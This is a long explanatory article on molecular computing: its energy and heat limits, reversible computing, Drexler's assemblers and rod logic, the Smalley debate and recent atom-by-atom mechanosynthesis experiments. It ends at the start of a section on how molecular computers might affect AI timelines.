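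With so few defects, chipmakers need only switch off large blocks. Nvidia's H100 processor has 144 blocks of cores, but the main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell chips in which some blocks don't work. Memory chips have spare rows and columns for the same reason. Engineers have also proposed keeping cores that can't carry out certain instructions and moving a program to another core whenever it needs one of those instructions.

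Replacing large blocks would not work at an error rate of one in 3,000. A core of a million transistors would contain over 300 bad ones, and so would every spare core. As the error rate rises, the replaceable units have to be smaller, and more of the machine goes into testing and connecting them.

The closest thing to a recent revival of Teramac is a commercial processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which the American chip company Cerebras introduced in 2024. It has 900,000 working cores out of about 970,000. It includes spare cores and connections, and routes signals around the faulty ones. Each core is about a twentieth of a square millimetre, so a defect wastes very little silicon. But the cores are all made by lithography, and the processor needs far fewer spares than a self-assembled machine would.

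Von Neumann's idea that redundancy works only below a certain error rate has also become important in quantum computing. In December 2024 Google reported that its Willow chip had stored a quantum bit in groups of unreliable ones, and that the error rate roughly halved with each increase in the size of the group. NanoFabrics and SOSA do not appear to have had a similar revival. Their designers assumed that chemists would soon supply the wires, switches and nodes, but nobody has yet assembled a complete SOSA node.

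## What limits do energy and heat set on molecular computers?

If a molecular computer were as dense as its advocates hoped and ran as fast as a silicon chip, its own heat would destroy it. A cubic centimetre of molecular switches would release about 400 million watts, the output of a medium-sized power station, even if each switch used far less energy than a transistor does now. The machine would have to run slowly, leave most of its parts idle, or avoid erasing information.

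### The least heat that erasing a bit releases

Take a box that contains a single gas molecule at temperature T. The molecule stands for 0 in the left half of the box and for 1 in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. One way is to remove the partition between the halves and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so slowly compressing the gas from V to V/2 takes the work

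W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2, with v running from V/2 to V.

The temperature stays the same, so all this energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 K it comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

No other mechanism can erase a bit while releasing less heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM published this limit in 1961.

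### Why a reliable switch needs more

A switch stays in its state because an energy barrier E separates its two states. The chance that heat carries it over the barrier during an operation is about e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance would be one in two. At 20 kT it is about two in a billion, and at 40 kT about four in a billion billion.

A machine with a billion switches, each operating a billion times a second, performs about 9 × 10²² operations a day. To keep thermal errors to an average of one a day, its switches need energy barriers of about 53 kT. Raising the barriers by another 6 kT would reduce the average to one error a year.

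The alternative is to use less reliable switches and outvote their errors with redundant ones, but this takes far more energy. Von Neumann's multiplexing tolerates an error rate of 0.5%, which a barrier of 5.3 kT would provide. His example replaces each gate with 42,000 gates, which together would need over 200,000 kT.

A circuit built with CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, loses the energy of the barrier as heat whenever a switch changes state. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites earlier estimates of the minimum loss that range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 7 to 145 kT. A figure of 100 kT per operation is therefore reasonable for a very good molecular switch.

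### What chips use now

Ho and colleagues list typical energies for a modern chip. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 240,000 kT.

| Operation | Energy | In units of kT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ | 24,000 to 24 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ | 36 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 600 fJ | 145 million |
| Reading or writing a bit in main memory | about 5,000 fJ | 1.2 billion |
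| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ | 240 million to 2.4 billion |

Nvidia's H100 processor as a whole uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or about 700 fJ per operation. Nvidia rates its newer Blackwell Ultra, which it began shipping in 2025, at about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second on up to 1,400 watts. That is about 93 fJ, or 22 million kT, per operation, although four-bit operations are simpler than 16-bit ones.

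An arithmetic operation takes many switches, so these figures exaggerate the gap between a transistor and a 100 kT switch. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, a typical proportion, the chip uses about 12,000 kT per switch, including the wires.

The wires probably use most of the energy. Charging a wire loses ½CV², where V is the voltage and C the capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, almost regardless of its thickness. At 0.7 volts, a wire 10 nm long loses about 120 kT each time it charges, and one a micrometre long loses about 12,000 kT. Making the switches smaller therefore saves little energy unless the wires get shorter too. This favours fine-grained computers, which need few long wires.

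Lowering the voltage would also reduce the loss, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. But heat spreads out the energies of the electrons, so a transistor at room temperature needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. At the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, the current is only about four times as large in the "on" state as in the "off" state. Ho and colleagues take 100 millivolts as the lowest realistic voltage for a practical chip.

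### A cubic centimetre of switches

At Carter's most optimistic density, one switch per 10 nm cube, a cubic centimetre would hold 10¹⁸ switches. If each operated 10⁹ times a second and used 100 kT, or 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the block would release

10¹⁸ × 10⁹ × 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁸ watts.

This much power would heat the same volume of water from room temperature to boiling in less than a microsecond. Each square centimetre of the block's surface would have to give off about 10,000 times as much power as the same area of the Sun's surface. Even at the Landauer limit, the block would release almost 3 million watts.

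An H100 gives off roughly 90 watts per square centimetre of chip. If the cooling could remove 100 watts through each of the block's six faces, the 600 watts would allow about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Each switch could then operate about 1,400 times a second. Alternatively, one switch in 700,000 could run at full speed while the others stayed idle. That would suit a memory, which holds most of its data without changing it.

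The heat also has to reach the surface. In a solid block that conducts heat as badly as most plastics, the centre would have to be over 10,000 degrees hotter than the outside to shed 600 watts. With a difference of 50 degrees, the block could shed only about 2 watts. A dense organic computer would therefore need coolant flowing through it, and the channels would take up space. The problem gets worse as the block grows, because a block twice as wide has eight times as many switches but only four times the surface.

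These heat limits apply to fast switches. If 10¹⁸ molecules each took one step a second and released 100 kT per step, they would produce 0.4 watts in total, so slow chemistry limits DNA computing in solution long before heat does.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer discards information. An AND gate does this, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. So does an adder that replaces two numbers with their sum, since 6 could be 2 + 4 or 1 + 5. An adder that outputs x and x + y discards nothing, because subtraction recovers y.

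Landauer thought that a computer that never erased anything would fill its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The machine records its steps as it computes, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards to undo the record, leaving only the input and the answer. Bennett's method lets a reversible computer run any ordinary program without excessive extra memory, according to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), a three-part study of the physical limits of reversible computers.

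In principle, a reversible computer could run without power. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined one made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, whose collisions would carry out the logic. Bennett calculated that the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting these errors would discard information, which releases heat.

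### How a Brownian computer works

In Bennett's Brownian computer, random thermal motion carries a molecule back and forth between successive steps of a calculation, much as the enzyme that copies a gene can move either way along the DNA. A slight excess of fuel molecules makes forward steps more likely than backward ones.

Suppose the molecule attempts λ steps a second, and each goes forwards with probability p and backwards with probability q. Its bias is b = p − q, so it makes bλ steps of progress a second. Each step of progress releases

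kT ln(p/q) ≈ 2b·kT

of heat, where the approximation holds if b is small. When forward steps are twice as likely as backward ones, this equals kT ln 2, the same as erasing a bit. With a bias of 0.01 it is only 0.02 kT, but the molecule makes just one step of progress for every hundred it takes. There is no minimum. Running ten times slower cuts the heat per step tenfold and the total power a hundredfold.

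Other designs face the same tradeoff between speed and heat. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that the heat per operation rises at least in proportion to the speed in any computer, quantum or classical, that is in thermal contact with its surroundings. The same should apply to the mechanical logic that Drexler proposed.

### The most that a given volume can compute

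Earley derives the best total speed of a reversible computer from these rates. If all its parts together attempt R steps a second, they make bR steps of progress and release about 2b²R·kT of heat a second. If the cooling can remove a power P, the total speed is at most

√(PR/2kT).

P grows with the surface area A and R with the volume V, so the reversible computer's speed grows as √(AV), or V^(5/6). A conventional computer, which erases information at every step, is limited by its surface area alone, so its speed grows as V^(2/3). Doubling the width therefore makes the reversible computer about 5.7 times faster and the conventional one 4 times faster. Each part of the reversible computer slows down as the computer grows, but the number of parts rises faster than their speed falls.

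The table below applies this to the cubic centimetre of 10¹⁸ parts with 600 watts of cooling. The last row assumes each part attempts 10⁹ steps a second.

| Kind of operation | Heat per operation | Total operations per second | Operations per part per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor with wires, as in an H100 | 12,000 kT | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| Very good molecular switch | 100 kT | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,400 |
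| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.69 kT | 2.1 × 10²³ | 210,000 |
| Ideal reversible step | 0.017 kT | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 million |

The reversible block would beat the Landauer limit by a factor of about 40, but only because its parts are so fast. Earley's example is a sphere with a radius of one metre, made of 10 nm particles that each attempt one step a second. If the surface can radiate 500 watts per square metre, the bias can be as high as about 0.4, which gives around 1.7 × 10²⁴ steps a second. An ideal machine at the Landauer limit could do slightly more with the same cooling. With slow molecules, reversibility gives an advantage only in very large machines.

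Earley also notes that the machine has to repair itself. Heat and radioactive decay damage parts throughout the volume, and repairing them releases heat, which eventually brings a very large reversible computer back to the V^(2/3) rule. This could be a particular problem for self-assembled machines, because self-assembly depends on bonds that break fairly easily.

### When molecules have to work together

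The V^(5/6) result assumes that every part works on its own. In the second part of the series, Earley considers two molecular computers that need to exchange data, and compares them to wagons on crossing railway tracks, where neither can pass the junction unless both are there. An ordinary computer would wait for the other, but waiting isn't reversible, because a machine running backwards would have no record of when to leave. The first wagon to arrive therefore usually drifts back down its track before the other arrives.

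Each wagon is at the junction for roughly a fraction b of the time, where b is its bias, so both are there at once for about b² of the time. An ordinary step of progress takes 1/(bλ), while a meeting takes at least about 1/(b²λ). In the cubic centimetre above, the bias would be about 0.0085, so a step would take about a tenth of a microsecond and a meeting about 14 microseconds. The bias gets smaller as the computer grows, so communication eventually almost stops.

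Earley suggests letting only a small fraction of the parts communicate at any time and giving those parts a larger share of the fuel. This works for problems that split into nearly independent pieces. It would work much less well for a design like SOSA, where every addition passes carries from node to node.

Shared memory causes a similar problem. A single molecule can't store much, so it would have to borrow memory units from a common pool and return them later. But each unit borrowed lowers the concentration of those left, which makes the next one harder to obtain. Earley shows in the third part that if the units float freely, a weakly driven computer can use at most a fraction of about 2b of the pool, which is less than 2% with the bias of 0.0085. Attaching the units to long carrier molecules makes more of the pool available, but Earley found no scheme that works fully without extra energy.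 The proposed remedy draws that energy from the surrounding fuel and slows the reaction by a factor of about 1/b, similar to the delay for a meeting.

Earley (2021) concludes in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* that these interactions undermine the V^(5/6) result for molecular computers, though reversible ones could still scale better than irreversible ones. The last row of the table is therefore an upper limit, and a useful molecular computer would probably fall well short of it.

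### How much room silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They started with the simplest useful operation in machine learning, a four-bit multiplication. A minimal circuit for it has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. A practical chip also has to control the calculation, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. They then added the energy used by the wires, assuming average lengths of 12.5 to 190 nm and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

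"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the limit. That is about 51,000 kT per operation, most of it used by the wires, and about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Energy efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023.

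The H100 has no four-bit mode, so they assumed that an operation with a quarter as many bits takes a sixteenth of the energy. Blackwell Ultra's rated four-bit performance allows a more direct comparison, which leaves room for a 440-fold improvement.

The estimate excludes reversible circuits, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes and designs that combine memory with logic, so some molecular computers might do better. If a molecular computer could multiply with 30 switches at 100 kT each, it would use 3,000 kT, about a seventeenth of the central estimate for silicon, not counting wires or control circuits. A molecular computer that erases information would thus have a fairly small advantage over the best possible silicon, but could have a very large one over today's chips.

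### Reversible chips you can almost buy

Silicon circuits can also recover energy. If a circuit charges a wire slowly, over a time t, it loses about CV² × RC/t instead of ½CV², where R is the resistance. Taking twice as long halves the loss, as in a Brownian computer. The circuit then has to take the charge back and reuse it.

Vaire, a London company that Earley co-founded, has built a test chip called Ice River that does this. Its power supply works like a pendulum and sits on the chip, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank worked on test systems for reversible logic at MIT in the 1990s.

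Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for the adder on Vaire's chip and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors. A factor above 1 counts as a net gain. The chip uses an old 22 nm process and runs at 500 MHz. If the factor compares a conventional circuit's energy use with the adder's, the adder saves about 29%, which agrees with the 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. In May 2025 Vaire said the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this, as Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune.

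Earley told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple and that the second would aim for competitive speed, power and area. Vaire's profile for the AI Infra Summit promises a route to production chips this decade, and the company believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30% saving in a test circuit is very weak support for that. The chip saves energy that conventional circuits waste in charging their wires. This saving is unrelated to the Landauer limit, which is still thousands of times below the energy that a transistor and its wires use.

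Customers may not pay much for the saving either. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. Cutting that by 30% would save $900, so a reversible chip would be worth buying only if it cost little more and ran almost as fast. It would be more attractive where power or cooling limits how many chips a data centre can run.

### What the brain does with 20 watts

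The human brain is slow, dense and self-organised, and it runs on about 20 watts. It has a volume of around 1,300 cubic centimetres, so it releases only about 0.015 watts per cubic centimetre. Blood flows through the whole volume and carries the heat away while warming by less than half a degree. The brain's neurons are also mostly idle. Many can fire a hundred times a second or more, but on average they fire perhaps once a second or less.

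ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency, states that AI needs orders of magnitude more energy than natural intelligence. Whether this also holds per operation depends on what counts as an operation. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, probably pass on a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. That gives 20 to 2,000 fJ per signal, or 5 million to 500 million kT. Blackwell Ultra's 93 fJ for a four-bit operation lies within this range, so the chip is about as efficient as the brain if a synaptic signal is worth one such operation, but far less efficient if it is worth a thousand. Uncertainty about how many operations a signal is worth is also why estimates of the brain's total computation, which some AI forecasts use, differ by many orders of magnitude.

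Either way, the brain uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Its one clear advantage over a chip is that a synapse stores the strength of a connection where it is used. Reading a four-bit number from main memory takes a processor about 20,000 fJ, over 200 times the energy of the operation that uses the number, so the processor has to reuse each number many times to be efficient.

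## Would building atom by atom with machines work better than self-assembly?

Machines that build atom by atom could in theory make far better computers than self-assembly could, but self-assembly is far ahead in the laboratory. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company trying to build atom by atom, reported a pattern of 18 carbon atoms in 2026, while a single piece of DNA origami contains hundreds of thousands of atoms.

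Eric Drexler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the plan in September 1981, six months after Ulmer described a genome for a computer.

### Why hold the molecules in place?

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and force them together at a chosen spot, instead of leaving them to collide at random. From 1986 he described such a machine, the assembler, in more detail. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the assembler to an industrial robot. Drexler worked out the physics in his thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

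The main advantage of building with machines is that a few kinds of positioning tool could build a circuit with any layout, whereas a self-assembled circuit needs many different binding sites to put its parts in different places.

The product could also be much stiffer. Self-assembly depends on weak bonds, but an assembler could use strong covalent bonds throughout and make parts from a material like diamond, which is at least a hundred times as stiff as a typical protein.

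Stiffness matters because heat shakes the tool. If the tool's stiffness is s, the chance that it is more than a distance d off to the side at any moment is

e^(−s·d²/2kT).

If the next site is 0.38 nm away, a typical spacing along a row of silicon atoms, an error of more than 0.19 nm could bring the tool to the wrong atom. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre would be that far off about 1% of the time. At 10 newtons per metre, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁸. These figures count only errors of aim, and the reaction itself can still go wrong.

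Drexler did not expect perfect products. He pointed out that some cells copy DNA with only about one error per 10¹¹ bases, because they check the copy for errors. If a machine checks each step, the final error rate is roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses.

He estimated that a cube 100 nm on a side, containing about 10⁸ atoms, could store a bit or perform a logic operation and also pass signals on. That gives 10¹⁵ elements per cubic centimetre, the lower end of Carter's range.

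### Rod logic

Drexler's best-known computer is purely mechanical. It consists of rods about a nanometre thick that slide in channels and cross one another at right angles. A rod that has slid forward stands for 1, and one that has stayed back stands for 0.

Each rod has knobs along its length. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block a knob on the other. At each step, the machine sets the input rods, then pulls on the output rod through a spring. If a knob is in the way, the spring stretches and the output rod stays at 0. Otherwise the rod slides to 1. If two input rods each block the output rod when they are at 0, it can slide only when both are at 1, which makes an AND gate. If they each block it when they are at 1, it can slide only when both are at 0, which makes a NOR gate. Any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates alone.

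According to Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's example processor would have a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, which store numbers, in a cube about 400 nm on a side. It would run at about a gigahertz on 60 nanowatts.

Ten billion of these processors would take up less than a cubic millimetre, use 600 watts and carry out around 10¹⁹ instructions a second. An H100 uses similar power but performs about a ten-thousandth as many 16-bit operations a second, although an instruction isn't quite the same as an arithmetic operation. Packed together, the processors would release about a million watts per cubic centimetre, so they would have to be spread out for cooling.

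Each gate would lose about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, some 220 times less than the Landauer limit. This is possible because the rods slide back after each step without erasing any bits. Together, the gates would use only 13 of the 60 nanowatts, and most of the rest would presumably go to the registers, which do erase bits.

All these figures are calculations, and they have changed over time. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, put the loss in rod logic at about 10⁻²¹ joules per gate, nearly 80 times as much. Nobody has built a molecular rod-logic gate, so neither figure has been checked by measurement.

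Drexler thought there were better ways to compute than with sliding rods. In 1981 he called a molecular version of Charles Babbage's mechanical computer "a crude approach" and suggested that moving electrons or protons would be more subtle. But mechanical parts are easier to analyse, so they give a rough lower bound on what atomically precise hardware could do.

### Links and joints

Rod logic needs several kinds of moving parts, and its rods rub against their channels. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for a computer made only of rigid bars and hinges.

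The design starts with a parallelogram of hinged bars on a fixed base. It represents 0 when it stands upright and 1 when it leans over. Two parallelograms joined by another bar, as long as their sides, form a "lock". While both stand upright, either can lean. Once one leans, the connecting bar is no longer parallel to the other's sides, so the other can't move.

A "balance" is a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle. Each end is attached to a lock. The input data hold one end still, so when the clock pushes on the middle hinge, only the other end moves. The data therefore determine which output the clock moves. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into logic gates and memory, which are enough for a general-purpose computer.

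They also designed a molecular lock of 120,695 carbon and hydrogen atoms, measuring about 27 × 32 × 7 nm, with single chemical bonds as hinges. They calculated that each hinge would lose 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation at 100 MHz, and that the whole lock would lose about ten times as much, or roughly 1/170,000 of kT.

The estimate covers only friction in the hinges, and it comes from simulations of isolated rotors. A real computer would also lose energy in its clock and through interactions between neighbouring parts, and it would have to use reversible logic throughout. The lock also takes up nearly a hundred times the volume that Drexler's processor allows per gate.

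Merkle and colleagues write that nobody has yet built a working system of this kind. They calculated that a version made with ordinary micromachining could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's first processor had in 1971. *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design* (2019) includes their paper in a list of recent work on mechanical computing, most of which it says lacks a straightforward way to scale up. CBN Nano Technologies now owns a patent on the design, *Mechanical computing systems*, and Merkle and Freitas are co-authors of the company's papers.

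### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. He wrote that each atom in a chemical reaction responds to all the others nearby, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, which would make them too big for enough fingers to fit around the reaction. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom may bond to a finger so that the assembler can't release it.

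Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied that many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can be fixed to a surface and the other to a single tool. They accepted that some tools would be too sticky but saw no reason why all should be. They also pointed to the ribosome, which joins amino acids in a specified order and has neither problem.

In a second exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the known ones work in water and that life has never used them to make a silicon crystal or steel. He asked what chemistry could do the same without water, and predicted that simply pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor a solvent, because holding the molecules in position keeps them away from anything else they might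 react with.

Smalley asked a good question about chemistry without water, and in 2003 Drexler could answer it only with calculations. Smalley's claim of impossibility was weaker, because he needed to show that no tool could work but gave only general reasons why many would fail.

### Should small machines be soft?

In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, argued that Drexler's machines are a poor fit for the nanoscale, not that they break any physical law. At that scale, water is like treacle, heat shakes everything, and surfaces stick together. Cells make use of these conditions, while a rigid machine has to resist them. A cell's parts are soft, find one another through random motion, stick together in the right places, and work by changing shape.

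Jones later listed problems that advocates of rigid machines would have to solve. Atoms at a surface tend to rearrange, so a tiny piece of diamond might not keep its designed shape. Closely fitting parts might jam as they shake. Machinery with so much surface for its size might lose a lot of energy to friction. A sealed machine would also have to take in raw materials without letting in water or other contaminants.

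This case is probably weakest for computers. Unlike a medical device, which has to work in the body's fluids, a computer can sit in a sealed vacuum and exchange only power and signals with the outside. Soft machinery is also slow. DNA tiles take about 17 seconds to attach, while Drexler's rods would move in a nanosecond. Merkle and colleagues partly answer the worry about friction by replacing sliding surfaces with single-bond hinges. Jones's point about surfaces is harder to dismiss, and experiments have since shown that it matters.

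In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed *Nanosystems* in its report *A Matter of Size*. The committee accepted that engineers could calculate how the systems the book describes might perform, but concluded that their eventual speed, error rates and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory.

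### What microscopes have built

People have been moving single atoms since about 1990 with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that tunnels between them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first positioned xenon atoms on nickel, then learned to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon with the microscope's current. Exposing the bare spots to a gas can then put phosphorus or arsenic atoms there. Researchers have made single-atom transistors and quantum devices this way, but the gas molecules land at random angles, and the method works for only a few elements.

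Using the microscope's tip as a chemical tool is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. Barrera and colleagues at CBN avoided this problem by swapping the usual roles of probe and surface. The product grows on the flat end of their probe, a silicon chip, and upright molecules on the surface opposite serve as the tools. Each tool is a rigid cage with three legs that bond to the surface and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe's atoms.

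To use a tool, the operator removes the iodine with a higher voltage, which leaves a very reactive carbon atom at the top. The operator then lines this atom up with the target, switches the voltage off, moves the two surfaces together, and pulls them apart. In its first test, the method removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

When the tool meets bare silicon, its carbon bonds to a silicon atom. If the bond between the carbon pair and the cage breaks as the surfaces separate, the pair stays on the chip. If the silicon atom's bonds to its neighbours break instead, the tool pulls that atom out. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool with a germanium atom connecting the carbon pair to the cage left the pair behind only 54% of the time. A new tool had shorter legs and used a carbon atom in place of the germanium, because carbon forms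 a stronger bond. It pulled out a silicon atom every time.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the original tool but prepared the chip differently. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed just two hydrogen atoms at each spot where they wanted a carbon pair. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms.

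| Operation | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

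These experiments contradict Smalley's claim that fingers must be too fat and too sticky. A single tool, working in a vacuum, put carbon where the operator wanted it and let go. But Smalley was right that pushing alone isn't enough, since success depended on choosing the right atom in the tool and preparing the right surroundings on the chip. Crowding may also be a problem. The last carbon step had the lowest success rate, and Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new carbon sometimes bonded to the neighbouring chain. With 32 attempts, though, the drop could be chance.

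Some evidence also supports Jones. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms rearranged into new pairs, even at 4 kelvin. Designers would have to predict such changes or choose structures that don't change. The carbon pairs were much more stable and stayed in place for days to weeks at the same temperature.

The evidence comes from one company that wants to sell the technology, has filed patents on it, and doesn't make the underlying data public. The researchers also inferred the structures largely by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. The high success rates are plausible, but independent laboratories should repeat the experiments.

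### How far is this from a computer?

Placing the carbon for one molecular lock two atoms at a time would take about 43,800 transfers. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the machine's error rate could be no higher than about one in 63,000. Cowie and colleagues' error rate on prepared sites is about one in 15. DNA tiles are far more accurate, with about one error per 3,200 tiles, and each tile contains over a thousand atoms.

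Checking for errors would greatly reduce them. The microscope can inspect the site after every step, and Blue and colleagues used it to find and remove a stray silicon atom. If checks missed only one error in a thousand and the machine could undo all the others, an error rate of one in 15 would fall to one in 15,000. But some errors may be impossible to undo, and nobody has tested this kind of correction over a long sequence.

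Speed is an even bigger problem. The operator moves the tool closer in steps of 0.05 nm and takes a new image after each step until something changes. Neither of the 2026 papers gives a building speed. Even at one transfer every ten minutes, placing the carbon for a single lock would take ten months. Drexler proposed about a million operations a second, and at that rate the same work would take 0.04 seconds. Each of CBN's tools also works only once, so the probe has to move to a fresh molecule for each transfer.

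A faster arm alone would not be enough. Smalley calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need millions of years to make a few grams of material. Drexler's answer was to have assemblers build more assemblers. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* makes the case with potatoes, which are full of intricate molecular machinery but cost very little because a potato can make more potatoes. Open Philanthropy, a funder, lists the claim that factories using this technology could double themselves in under 10⁴ seconds, or about three hours. At that rate, a single assembler would become 10¹⁸ in a week. But CBN's builder is a laboratory microscope that can't yet make any of its own parts.

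Self-assembly has this parallelism from the start. For now, it is also more accurate per part and produces far more. Positional assembly is better at putting strong bonds in arbitrary places, and self-assembled circuits lack such bonds.

### Proteins first

Drexler originally planned to use both methods, one after the other. In his 1981 paper, the first molecular machines would be proteins that assemble themselves. They would then hold and position reactive molecules to build a second generation of machines with stiff, covalently bonded parts. The second generation could work without water and at extreme temperatures, so it could use more reactive chemicals.

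Like Ulmer, Drexler had to explain how anyone could design proteins without being able to predict how they fold. He argued that design is easier than prediction because an engineer can choose sequences that fold predictably, whereas natural proteins did not evolve to be predictable. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be more than enough to choose from.

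Drexler was right about that. In 2003, well over a decade before AlphaFold, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed and made a protein with a fold unknown in nature. Drexler also wrote that if proteins proved too hard, engineers could use another chain molecule that folds more predictably. DNA now fills that role, for example in the Oxford group's single-molecule device.

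Small molecular machines can also build things in a set order. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring that moves along a molecular track, picks up amino acids one by one and joins them into a short chain. About 10¹⁸ of these machines worked at the same time and made milligrams of the chain. This combines the parallelism of ordinary chemistry with some of the control that Drexler wanted, although the amino acids must already be in the right order on the track.

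CBN is trying to skip the protein stage by using a microscope as the first assembler. This lets it work with strong bonds in a vacuum from the start, but it can build at only one site at a time. The protein and DNA route can produce machines in huge numbers, but nobody has yet used those machines to build a stiff, covalently bonded machine part, let alone a second generation of machines.

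## How would molecular computers change the timing of advanced AI?

Molecular computers could bring forward advanced AI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) only if they were built before it arrives, which now looks unlikely. Even a hundredfold improvement over silicon would match only about three years of recent growth in the computation that developers use to train AI. The case for molecular computers speeding up AI looked much stronger around 2000, when many forecasters expected progress in silicon to stall at about the time computers caught up with the brain.

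### The argument from the brain

The argument rests on the assumption that a machine needs about as much computing power as a human brain to match human intelligence. Its other premises are that silicon chips will stop improving before such machines are cheap, and that molecular computers will then continue the growth in computing power.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power of the human brain. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with the computation a robot needs to find edges in an image, then scaling up to the whole brain.

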